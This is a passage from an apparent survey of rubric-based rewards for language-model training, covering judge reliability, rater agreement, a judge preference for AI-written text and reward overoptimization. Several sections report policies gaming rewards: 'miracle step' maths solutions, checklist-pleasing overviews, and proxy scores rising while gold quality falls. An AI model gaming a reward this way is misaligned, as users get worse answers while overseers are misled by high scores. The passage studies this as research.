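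Code can check every item in a rubric if the developer chooses tasks that allow it. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*, wrote code that checks all 2,228 rubric items for 100 office tasks, such as editing documents and spreadsheets. They removed subjective requirements from the tasks, then compared the code's results with experts' judgments on each item and revised the code until the two were close enough.

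Ordinary requests to a chatbot are a different matter, and nobody appears to have measured the share for them across published rubric sets. *RubricHub* (2026) separates criteria that rules can check, such as word count, from those that need a model, such as tone. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* does not report a share, but its instructions for writing programs hint at a low one. They told the model that the safest choice was to leave a criterion to a human expert 95% of the time. (In practice, a judge graded it.)

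Even a simple criterion can be hard to capture in code. The fever rubric gives 2 points for warning against aspirin. A program that searched for "aspirin" would also give those points to an answer that recommended it. In a real example from the checklist study, a user asked for a Spanish translation of a greeting. One answer was a jumble of several languages, but the program gave it full marks for being in Spanish, while the judge gave it 0.

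Adding programs to the checklist judge had mixed effects on training. On FollowBench, the policy's score on content constraints rose from 55.2 to 66.4, but its score on format constraints, which programs check best, fell from 68.7 to 64.0. When training started from a base model that had not yet learned to follow instructions, the version without programs did better overall.

### Right answers from unsound reasoning

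In mathematics, an answer key can settle the criterion that seems to matter most, whether the final answer is correct. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied what a policy learns when that is the only criterion. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with RLVR and had four annotators examine the solutions that reached correct answers. Many of these solutions were unsound, and the annotators sorted the flaws into six types. One is numerical coincidence, such as cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. Another is the "miracle step", in which the model abruptly writes the right result after confused or failed working. In one solution, the model tried two pairs of functions that did not work, then proposed the correct pair without deriving it, checked a single case and declared the problem solved.

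The model may have remembered some of these answers. When the researchers made it answer without any intermediate steps and collected its 64 most likely answers, the correct one was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other kinds of unsound solution. The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is only a correlation, but RLVR rewards a remembered answer as much as one the model derived.

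They instead had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a rubric for each problem. A rubric might require a solution to justify each step or to check that it never divides by zero. A small reasoning judge, trained to match Gemini's scores, read the whole solution with the rubric and rated the solution from 0 to 10. Apart from the reward, training was the same as before.

| | RLVR | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
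| Conditions left unchecked | 232 | 113 |
| Unproven assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Errors that did not affect the answer | 67 | 118 |
| AIME 2024 problems with a sound solution in 1,024 attempts | 26.7% | 62.6% |

Mang and colleagues attribute the increase in harmless errors to more detailed working, which leaves more room for small slips.

Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the scores used to train the small judge, and graded the solutions in the final test as sound or unsound. Its grades agreed well with those of human experts, who found no sign that it favoured the rubric-trained policy. But the researchers did not train a policy on Gemini's scores without a rubric, which they considered too expensive, so some of the benefit may come from Gemini's mathematical ability rather than the rubrics. The small judge also made errors, and 17.6% of the solutions it rated 10 were unsound.

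Yu and colleagues improved a reward by leaving fewer decisions to a judge, but Mang and colleagues improved one by adding a judge where an answer key already provided an exact check. The answer key was accurate but measured too little of what makes a solution good.

### Judges with hidden documents

A judge that has the source document can check more than the final answer without relying entirely on its own knowledge. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) used a large model to write about 100,000 questions from scientific and technical documents, each with a rubric of 5 to 10 weighted criteria. The model being trained, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, saw only the question, so it had nothing to copy from. The judge also saw the rubric and the relevant passage, which meant it could catch errors without being an expert in the subject.

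After training, the policy earned 71.7% of the available points on new questions, up from 26.1%. A model trained to imitate answers from the same documents reached 41.8%. The judge that awarded these points had also supplied the training rewards, so the policy may have learned to write answers that this particular judge scores highly. Tests with answer keys are more convincing. Accuracy rose from 24.2% to 32.3% on GPQA-Diamond and from 25.2% to 33.9% on the larger GPQA set, although the starting scores were no better than guessing among four options. Gains on two mathematics tests were smaller, at 0.9 and 2.8 points.

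Bhattarai and colleagues' results come from one training run, with no comparison in which the judge lacked the passage. The results show that the whole procedure can work, but not how much the hidden documents contribute. Having the passage might also lead a judge to credit a vague response with details that appear only in the passage, since the grader in Yu and colleagues' audit gave more undeserved credit when it could see the right answer.

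### Does splitting a task make it easier to grade?

One argument for rubrics is that judging a single criterion is simpler than giving an overall score, which requires a judge to notice and weigh every relevant quality. *Prosa* (2026), a benchmark of Brazilian Portuguese conversations, uses separate criteria for this reason. Scoring criteria separately can also reduce halo effects, in which a good impression of one quality raises the marks for others. Psychologists have documented these effects in human raters since 1920, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites them as a reason to judge criteria one at a time.

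Splitting also lets independent errors partly cancel, and Bhattarai and colleagues calculate by how much. If the judge's error on each criterion has variance τ², the error in the weighted average has variance τ²/M, where

M = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The fever rubric has weights of 5, 2, 2, 2 and 1, so M = 144/38, or about 3.8. Its five criteria reduce noise as much as 3.8 equally weighted ones would, leaving 26% of the variance of a single verdict. If the errors on any two criteria have a correlation of 0.5, 63% of the variance remains.

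Experiments only partly support the argument. Gunjal and colleagues showed judges about 3,000 pairs of medical answers, each with an answer that practitioners had approved and a deliberately altered version of it. Judges of every size picked the approved answer more often when they had a rubric, and small judges improved most. But the judges gave each answer a single rating based on the whole rubric, so the benefit came from having criteria rather than from scoring each criterion separately.

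*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) tested splitting more directly, by correlating judges' scores with human ratings. For one essay task with a complicated overall rubric, most of the split versions correlated slightly better, at up to 0.464 compared with 0.437. For instruction following, however, GPT-4o's correlation was 0.167 with separate criteria and 0.536 with an overall judgement. The paper points to the complexity of the criteria and the method of combining them as possible reasons for the difference. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) summarises its findings as favouring a separate call to the judge for each criterion, but not more complex rubrics.

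Splitting can therefore make each question easier, but the answers still have to be combined. This is a small problem when quality is close to the sum of its parts. In a spreadsheet, for example, each correct total is useful even if the headings are wrong. Even so, Zhou and colleagues could not rely on a sum alone. They score the whole task 0 if a file fails any usability check, such as whether it opens. They also note that no one can list every way to damage a file. A rubric can give credit for avoiding faults, as in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), but only for faults its writer thought of.

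Judgement and emphasis are harder to split into separate criteria. An answer about the feverish baby could meet all five criteria and score 12/12 but put six paragraphs on thermometers before the advice to seek care. The developer could add a criterion about putting that advice first, but five points make ten pairs, and the order or emphasis within any pair might matter for some answer. Originality is harder still, because a criterion that names the desired idea rewards every answer that repeats it, and one that only requires an original idea relies on the judge's opinion.

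The checklist researchers ran into this problem in early experiments, when policies trained to satisfy the checklists sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer. In response, they in effect put a holistic judgement back into the rubric. They gave every checklist the same criterion, with the maximum weight, for whether the response addressed the request directly, without unnecessary material, and suited the context.

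A better judge will not always solve the problem. In *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (2025), a judge used a rubric to grade classroom activities designed by different AI systems, and gave all the systems nearly full marks on several criteria. In written comments, expert teachers described clear differences in creativity and usefulness, but their numerical ratings were as inconclusive as the judge's.

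## Do rubrics remove disagreement between raters?

Early teams checked their human data by having two people compare the same answers and counting how often they made the same choice, which would be half the time if they chose at random. Stiennon and colleagues found that their raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues reported 73% agreement among the raters who produced InstructGPT's training data and 77% among a separate group who produced none of it. Bai and colleagues, who had largely let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" meant, found about 63% agreement between the crowdworkers and Anthropic's researchers.

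Rubrics should help if people disagree mainly because the question is vague. A rater asked "Which answer is better?" has to decide what matters, while one asked "Does the answer tell the parent to seek care now?" mostly doesn't. But people also disagree because they want different things, and a clearer question does not change that.

### Noise and differences of opinion

An agreement rate cannot show whether raters made mistakes or held different views. Take the 73% among Stiennon and colleagues' researchers. Suppose that everyone would prefer the same answer after careful thought, but that each person picks the other one by mistake with probability e. Two people disagree when exactly one of them slips, so

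2e(1 − e) = 0.27

which gives e ≈ 0.16. Now suppose instead that nobody ever slips, but that 84% of people prefer one answer in each pair and 16% prefer the other. Two people chosen at random will again agree 73% of the time.

A developer could tell random slips from differences of opinion by showing raters the same pair twice, some time apart. Raters who slip at random 16% of the time would contradict themselves 27% of the time, while raters with settled views would repeat their choices. Taking the majority of three raters would cut the error rate from slips to about 7%, but when raters differ in opinion, adding more of them only measures the split more precisely.

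Training on pairwise comparisons treats both kinds of disagreement alike. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 60/40 split becomes a reward gap of

ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41

Suppose 60% of parents want a short instruction about their feverish baby and 40% want the reasons as well. A reward gap of 0.41 then looks like a mild preference that everyone shares, even if both groups feel strongly. After enough optimisation, the parents who wanted reasons would almost never get them. A small gap would be a reasonable way to express doubt if the 40% had misread the answers.

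A rubric can hide minority views before grading begins. Whoever writes it decides whether "explains the reasons" is a criterion. Every judge could then agree on whether an answer meets that criterion without anyone changing their mind about whether it should count.

### Do narrower questions raise agreement?

Expertise and careful instructions do not guarantee much more agreement than the early teams had. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 16 experts, all with at least a master's degree, compared pairs of long research reports. The researchers defined four qualities for them to consider and ranked the qualities by priority for cases where they conflicted. Before starting, each expert had to match the researchers' labels on at least 80% of 20 practice pairs. At least three experts then judged each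 of 5,651 pairs. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time, and the experts were unanimous on 57.8% of the pairs.

That is close to the InstructGPT figure, although these pairs were probably harder to compare because the team had kept only the two best reports for each question. Agreement also varied by topic. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.503 for law and regulation and 0.348 for the arts. If chance agreement is 50%, experts agreed on about 75% of comparisons in law and regulation and 67% in the arts.

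These experts were still making holistic judgements. When judges score separate criteria, a small experiment with models suggests that the wording of the criteria matters a great deal. Cochran (2026), in *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki*, had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro grade 26 answers to questions about a collection of research papers. Each judge scored the answers from 1 to 10 on four criteria. A rank correlation of 1 means the two judges ranked the answers in the same order, and 0 means their rankings were unrelated.

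| Criterion | Rank correlation between judges |
|---|---|
| Connects findings from two or more papers | 0.81 |
| Forms a unified narrative | 0.65 |
| Names contradictory findings | 0.41 |
| Bases its claims on the source material | 0.04 |

The raters agreed most on the criterion defined by something they could count, and least on the one that required a single overall rating of how well every claim in an answer was supported. Cochran cautions that this does not prove concreteness caused the difference, because the experiment had only four criteria and never varied their wording. Gemini also gave many answers nearly full marks for support, so its scores had little variation for GPT-5.4's scores to match.

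When the question about support was split into smaller ones, two human annotators agreed with each other more than with the judge, GPT-5.4. The annotators decided whether the cited passage supported each of 100 individual claims, and they agreed on 94. GPT-5.4 agreed with one annotator on 69 of the same claims and with the other on 65. It was stricter in every disagreement. The annotator had accepted the claim, but GPT-5.4 marked it as only partly supported or, in a few cases, contradicted.

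*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* shows that how a developer asks about the criteria can matter as much as the criteria themselves. When GPT-4o marked all the criteria in one call, it tended to answer "yes" to everything, and its correlation with human ratings of instruction following was only 0.167. With a separate call for each criterion, the correlation rose to 0.464, still below the 0.536 for one overall score. Adding examples and background information helped with essays. For word choice on one essay task, it raised the correlation from 0.452 with separate calls alone to 0.554.

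On instruction following, GPT-4o's overall scores also matched the human ratings better when all three annotators had agreed. Some of the disagreement between judges and people is therefore over answers that people themselves disagree about, and no rewording of the judge's instructions can make it agree with every annotator.

### Comparing answers or grading them

Rubrics change both the scope and the form of the question a rater answers. A rater who compares two answers only has to decide which is better, while a judge with a rubric has to decide whether a single answer is good enough to meet the criteria. Raters who would rank the answers identically may still disagree about whether each one meets them.

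Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in art in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*. Fifteen experts judged 150 Chinese paintings in three categories, with five experts per category. Each expert rated every painting in their category from 1 to 5 on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality, and also compared pairs of paintings on the same qualities. The researchers turned each expert's choices into a ranking and measured agreement between the experts with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). The average was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Comparisons produced more agreement in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality, and the advantage tended to be larger for more subjective qualities such as artistic conception.

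Each expert compared a painting with about 24 others on each quality but rated it only once, so occasional slips had more chance to cancel out in the comparisons. The researchers report that comparisons still produced better agreement when they equalised the number of judgements. A scale from 1 to 5 also leaves more room for disagreement than "met" or "not met", so a typical rubric may lose less agreement. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that breaking quality into parts is enough, because these experts were already judging one quality at a time and agreed better when they compared. The pairwise judge in *Rubric Curriculum RL* also answers a narrow question, but it doesn't need a fixed standard.

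### Why the agreement figures are hard to compare

It is tempting to set the 94% agreement on individual claims beside the 71.4% on research reports and conclude that narrow questions add 23 points. But the annotators accepted 78 and 82 of the 100 claims. Two people who accepted claims at random at those rates would already agree 68% of the time. Cohen's kappa, the version of kappa for two raters, corrects for this:

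kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Corrected for chance, agreement on the claims is (0.94 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.81. For the reports, chance agreement was about 50%, so 71.4% becomes 0.43. The people judging claims still agreed more after this correction, but their raw percentage was higher partly because they would have agreed 68% of the time by chance.

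Raw agreement is especially misleading when most answers meet the criteria. Suppose a doctor marks 90 of 100 criteria as met, and a judge marks all 100 as met. They agree on 90%, yet kappa is 0 because the judge has not distinguished met criteria from unmet ones. HealthBench compares its graders with physicians using macro-F1, which scores the "met" and "not met" verdicts separately and averages the two results. This judge scores 0.95 on "met" and 0 on "not met", for a macro-F1 of 0.47. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, each of five real judges was significantly less accurate on HelpSteer2, a dataset of human ratings, than a predictor that always gave the same answer.

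Agreement on single criteria also says little about agreement on a whole rubric. If two raters agree on each of ten criteria 90% of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they agree on all ten only

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

or 35% of the time. Their totals will usually be close, because most of their disagreements involve only one or two criteria. But training depends on how answers to the same prompt rank against one another, and those answers may be close too. Suppose that one answer really meets seven of ten equally weighted criteria and another meets six. If the 90% agreement comes from independent slips, each rater errs on about 5% of the criteria. A single rater would then put the better answer ahead 69% of the time, tie the two 24% of the time and reverse them 7% of the time. Agreement of 90% on each criterion can therefore coexist with a good deal of doubt about which answer deserves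 the higher reward.

### Choosing the criteria

The two methods differ most in when people disagree. Raters making pairwise comparisons disagree over particular answers, while much of the disagreement over a rubric takes place before any answer exists, when someone chooses the criteria and their weights.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, measured how much the choice of rubric matters. They gathered 1,147 pairs of answers in which people had already chosen the better one. For each prompt, human annotators wrote a rubric, a short list of yes/no criteria, without seeing the answers. Model judges then tried to pick the preferred answer with no rubric, with a rubric they wrote themselves, and with the human-written rubric.

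| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Switching from the judge's own rubric to the human one raised scores by 22 to 28 points for all seven judges in this comparison. More computing time did not close the gap. Gemini 3 Flash stayed at around 57% however many rubrics it sampled, but its score rose from 75.4% to 85.3% when the number of human criteria increased from two to eight.

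The gap is probably smaller on ordinary prompts, because the researchers chose difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. The models also wrote their rubrics from the prompt alone. When Gunjal and colleagues gave models a reference answer, the resulting rubrics trained a policy about as well as clinicians' rubrics did.

Model-written rubrics from five methods included 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the models' criteria matched nothing in the human lists. Zhang and colleagues call these unmatched criteria hallucinations, but that term is too strong because the human lists were short and could easily have left out sensible criteria.

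An example from Zhang and colleagues shows how hard it can be to separate a mistake from a difference of opinion. A user asks, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", without giving an interest rate. The human rubric requires the answer to ask for the rate rather than guess. The model's rubric checks the arithmetic under an assumed rate, so an answer that assumes 3% passes and one that asks for the rate fails. Zhang and colleagues count the model's rubric as a failure, and it would be one for someone planning a retirement. But another user might prefer a rough estimate with the assumption stated. Raters who held these two views would have split in pairwise comparisons, leaving a small gap between the answers' scores in the reward model. A rubric instead turns one view into a criterion that an answer either meets or misses.

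The human rubrics succeeded partly because of how the team handled disagreement. Two annotators wrote criteria independently, and a senior reviewer kept those with consensus and removed any that were subjective or ambiguous. This is a sensible way to get reliable verdicts, but it also means the reward is most likely to omit the qualities people argue about most, such as originality or tone.

### Choosing the weights

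Two doctors could accept the same five criteria, agree on every verdict and still disagree about which answer is better if they weight the criteria differently. In the fever rubric, raising one weight from 5 to 7 reversed the order of two answers.

If the judge weighs the criteria, this decision still has to be made, but the judge makes it. In one of Zhang and colleagues' cases, the human rubric required a complete piece of replacement code. The judge noted that one answer failed to provide it, then chose that answer anyway for its better explanation. In another, both answers broke an essential requirement, and the judge chose between them by counting how many other criteria each one met. The researchers describe judges treating requirements as if other merits could make up for missing them, which may explain part of the remaining error with human rubrics.

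Another option is to learn both criteria and weights from people's choices. Lv and colleagues trained a model to write rubrics and rewarded it when its rubric gave the higher score to the report experts preferred. On new pairs of reports, its rubrics picked the preferred report 65.7% of the time. Rubrics that GPT-5 wrote without this training did so 60.8% of the time, hardly better than the 60.3% GPT-5 achieved by rating reports with no rubric. A general rubric that people had written for all reports reached 48.8%, no better than guessing. With roughly 565 pairs in the test set, each figure has a standard error of about two percentage points. The benefit seems to have come from fitting the criteria to people's choices, not simply from having criteria.

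Fitting them in this way again hides disagreement between raters. The researchers labeled each pair by majority vote, so a pair that split the experts two to one counted the same as a unanimous one. A reward model trained on the individual votes could have learned that the preference in a split pair was weak.

Lv and colleagues also treat the experts' 71.4% agreement as a practical upper limit for their model, and conclude that most of its remaining errors come from ambiguous pairs. The limit is higher, because a model that always chose the side most experts favour would match the majority label more often than two individual experts match each other. If the disagreements came from independent mistakes and all pairs were equally hard, the limit would be about 92%. Many of the remaining errors could therefore be the model's own mistakes rather than the result of ambiguous pairs.

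### One judge in place of many raters

Repeated judgments from one judge don't cancel out errors as well as judgments from independent raters. If nine raters each misjudge a pair 16% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time. Asking one judge nine times removes only the variation between its runs. If it misunderstands the criterion, it will probably do so all nine times. The checklist study averaged 25 scores from one judge for each criterion, which made the scores steadier but could not correct a consistent bias.

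Human raters share biases too, as their preferences for copied sentences and answers with dead links suggest. The reward model was also a single network that repeated its own errors. But it learned from the choices of many people, about 40 in InstructGPT's case, so one person's odd habits had limited influence, while a judge model's biases affect every answer it grades.

These habits can also carry over from one criterion to another. In the essay-scoring experiments of *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, GPT-4o's overall scores correlated with its scores on separate criteria at 0.75 to 0.82, even when it marked all the criteria in one call. The human correlations were 0.59 to 0.68, but different people gave the overall and criterion scores, which would lower the correlation. In the instruction-following data, the same experts gave both,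 and their correlation was still lower, at 0.534 compared with 0.640 for GPT-4o using separate calls. Llama 3.1 did not show this higher correlation. GPT-4o may be more consistent than people, or it may be subject to a halo effect, which would keep its errors on different criteria from cancelling out.

A judge's verdict can even depend more on the rubric's wording than on the answer. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict judges' verdicts from the rubric text alone, with some success. Even a perfect judge's verdicts could be partly predictable this way, since some criteria are harder to meet than others. More worryingly, the judges often gave the same verdict after the researchers reversed either a criterion or an answer, which should have changed it.

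### A preference for AI-written text

The most striking evidence of a shared bias comes from academic writing. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), by a team largely from Meta, reports that model judges preferred model-written sections of papers to the experts' originals in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on the models involved. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) describes the procedure. The researchers removed a section, such as the introduction, from a published computer-science paper and asked a model to write a replacement within roughly 15% of the original length. A judge then compared the two sections in both orders, to control for any preference for the one it saw first.

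Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 each served as both writer and judge. Even the lowest figure was above 50%, so models favoring their own work cannot alone explain the preference. A panel containing both judges would not have removed the preference, because both shared it.

Rubrics made the problem worse. When GPT-5.6 wrote criteria for each task in the standard way, the AI-written section scored higher in every comparison. According to Novaknown, Meta found that these rubrics tended to reward breadth and fluent prose and to penalise the human authors' deliberate omissions. For example, if a model listed ten topics that an introduction might cover, another model could cover all ten, while an expert who left out six to make the argument clearer would fail six criteria.

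The experiment assumes that the published sections were better. Novaknown reports human judgements, but these compared a newly trained writer with its untrained version, so they do not test that assumption. AI-written text is sometimes better than human writing. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that AI reviews of journal articles beat reviews by well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. They also cite a study of 40 manuscripts in which two editors, who did not know which reviews came from AI, rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. A judge that preferred the AI reviews would have agreed with the editors on most of the criteria.

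*LitReview Arena* (2026) includes the human judgments that the Meta experiment lacks. Experts ranked human-written literature reviews first, but a Qwen judge reversed their order. For overall usefulness, it gave the human reviews an Elo score of 310 and GPT-5.2's reviews 2,490. On the usual chess scale, that gap implies that a human review would win about once in 280,000 comparisons, though the exact number means little. The judge did better at assessing whether a review covered the expected papers, where its scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts'. Again, the judge agreed most with people on a question with a fairly concrete answer.

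## Does the early pattern of overoptimization return?

A biased judge does limited harm when it grades a fixed set of answers, since only some of them will have the qualities it overrates. It does more harm in training because the policy produces more of whatever scored well. Even a slight preference for polished prose can eventually affect every answer. With early reward models, this led to overoptimization, in which scores rose while the answers got worse.

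### A reward model in place of the raters

Measuring this overoptimization with people would mean paying raters to compare answers throughout training. To avoid that expense, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the raters with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, the gold judge. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised answers for a small model's score, the proxy reward, and recorded the gold judge's score for the same answers.

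They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy reward. The policy itself stays the same, but the kept answers have a KL divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n from its usual output. The other method was reinforcement learning with PPO. Under both, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

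Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α sets how quickly the answers improve at first, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors eat into the improvement. Both depend on the reward model and the method. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.1, the best-of-n formula gives:

| d | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 9 | 2.1 |
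| 5 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 49 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 |

The slope of the curve is 1 − 0.2d, so the peak is at d = 5, or 25 nats. At 100 nats the answers are no better than before optimisation. Best-of-n could never get that far in practice, because even 25 nats would take about 200 billion answers per prompt. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to only 1,000 answers, and its predictions held when they went up to 60,000 answers, or 10 nats.

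For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at ln d = α/β − 1. With α still at 1 and β set to 0.4, the gain peaks at 1.8 at about 20 nats and falls to zero at about 148 nats. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so distances in nats are not directly comparable between the two methods.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to answers unlike those the reward model learned from, where a feature that used to go with quality no longer does. They show that if the reward model's errors were well-behaved noise, unrelated to quality, the gold score would lag behind the proxy reward but still rise with it.

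### What better reward models and more data changed

With larger reward models, training could go further before the gain peaked. In the reinforcement-learning runs, α was about the same for every size of reward model, while β fell smoothly as the models grew. The peak's position depends exponentially on β, so a small change in β moves it a lot. In the invented example, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.35 moves the peak from 20 nats to 41 and raises the best gain from 1.8 to 2.2.

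More comparisons also helped, although Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how much. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the results substantially, but making four passes over the same comparisons was no better than making one. The size of the policy made less difference than the researchers expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point.

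Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supplied the missing formula for data. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence allowed to the policy. The idea behind it is a simple selection problem. Suppose the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Someone who can identify the best of m random answers gains about σ√(2 ln m) over the average, which grows very slowly with m.

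A policy's gain from this kind of selection is at most the lower of two caps. A KL budget of K limits how far the policy can favour some answers over others, which caps the gain at σ√(2K). The other cap comes from the data. M comparisons include at most 2M different answers and, in the researchers' model, provide no information about the rest. If a share p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt, this caps the gain at σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

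The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on M of its comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. For each trained model, Aouad and colleagues found the highest gold score that any amount of best-of-n sampling could reach. For the smallest reward model, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this score, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve in ln M explained 99.0%, almost as much as the preferred formula, √(ln M), though the advantage of √(ln M) was clearer for larger reward models. Both formulas imply that additional comparisons bring steeply diminishing returns. For example, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by only 40%.

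The formula suggests that developers should let the KL budget grow in line with ln M. Stiennon and colleagues had 64,832 comparisons, so ln M was about 11, and their larger policy ended 14 nats from its start. The two figures are of the same order of magnitude, but the formula leaves out constants, and reinforcement learning uses KL less efficiently than the methods Aouad and colleagues tested. Those methods only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy, and the tests used no human labels. The formula also describes the height of the peak but not the decline beyond it.

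### What would M be for a judge?

A reward model is trained on a definite number of comparisons. Some judges are trained on a similarly countable set. Xie and colleagues' small classifier learned from GPT-4o's verdicts, so M could be the number of verdicts. But most rubric systems use a general-purpose model that nobody trained for the task. Its developer may have used human comparisons at some stage, but they concerned other prompts, and the model learned much of what it needs for grading from ordinary text.

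Counting criteria is no better, because criteria are instructions, whereas comparisons record which answers people preferred. One rubric set for science questions has 29,418 prompts with an average of about 27 criteria each, or nearly 800,000 in total, but many of them repeat from one prompt to the next.

The cap from the KL budget applies equally to a rubric reward, because it holds however the policy finds out which answers are good. The cap from the data does not carry over in the same way, because it assumes that an answer outside the comparisons is, as far as anyone knows, average. A judge can apply a criterion such as "says to seek care now" to an answer nobody has seen, so the judge's own errors limit the gain more than any shortage of data.

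A developer could still estimate an equivalent M for a judge by training policies against it, finding the highest gold score they reach, and working out how many comparisons a reward model would need to match that score. This number would be useful for comparing the two methods, but nobody appears to have measured it.

### The curve for rubric rewards

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tracked both kinds of score during rubric training in *Rubric Dropout*. They propose randomly leaving out criteria as a remedy, but their runs without dropout show what happens under the ordinary method. They trained Qwen3 models with GRPO on medical and science rubrics, sampling 16 answers per prompt. GPT-4o-mini, which is not a reasoning model, judged all of a rubric's criteria in one call. Every 20 steps, the policy answered questions from a separate benchmark, HealthBench-Hard for medicine or ResearchQA for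 science. GPT-4o-mini and a stronger gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then graded the same answers on the benchmark's own criteria.

In medicine, the 8-billion-parameter policy's gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined. GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers went on rising to 72%, and the gap between the judges widened from 29 points to 44. In science, the gold score peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and fell 21.5 points, to about 46%, by step 600. Smaller policies followed the same course:

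| Policy | Medicine: peak | Medicine: average, steps 400–600 | Science: peak | Science: average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| 4 billion | 27.9% | 23.2% | 63.2% | 41.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 19.8% | 16.3% | 50.3% | 34.4% |

The science result is hard to dismiss. The medical one is weaker because its peak is the highest of about 30 noisy measurements, which would look higher than a later average even if nothing had changed. This could explain part of a drop of 3 to 5 points. All but one of the configurations in the paper's main comparisons were run only once, so nobody knows how much the curves would vary with a different random seed.

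Yang and colleagues argue that a difference in strictness between the judges could not alone explain the divergence. If Claude always scored answers 30 points lower, its curve would still rise whenever GPT-4o-mini's did. They acknowledge that Claude's errors might change as the policy's style changes, which would change the curve's shape. In the late science runs, for example, every answer from the 8-billion-parameter policy ran to the length limit, so Claude may have been marking down unfinished answers. That would still be a real decline in quality, but a cruder one than a policy learning to fool a judge.

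Because both judges used the benchmark's criteria, the gap between them comes from the judging, not from faults in the training rubrics. Gao and colleagues' experiment was similarly limited because it measured the distance between two reward models but not any difference between the gold reward model and what people wanted.

A developer who watched only the training reward would have seen nothing wrong. Late in training, when the gold scores were down, the 8-billion-parameter policies were earning 98.0% of the available reward on the training prompts in medicine and 94.8% in science. *SciLENS* (2026) describes an agent for scientific research trained on rubrics for 1,200 steps, twice as long as Yang and colleagues' main runs. The reward climbed quickly and levelled off near 80, which the researchers took as confirmation that the policy had avoided "optimization collapse". The policy may have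 avoided it, but the reward would have followed much the same path if the quality of the agent's reports had peaked a thousand steps earlier.

### Has the pressure on the grader grown?

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), still gives the early objective, with its KL penalty, as the standard for training on human feedback. Rubric training often omits the penalty, as in the main runs of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. Nobody seems to have counted how many rubric systems omit it, and Yang and colleagues do not report whether they used one.

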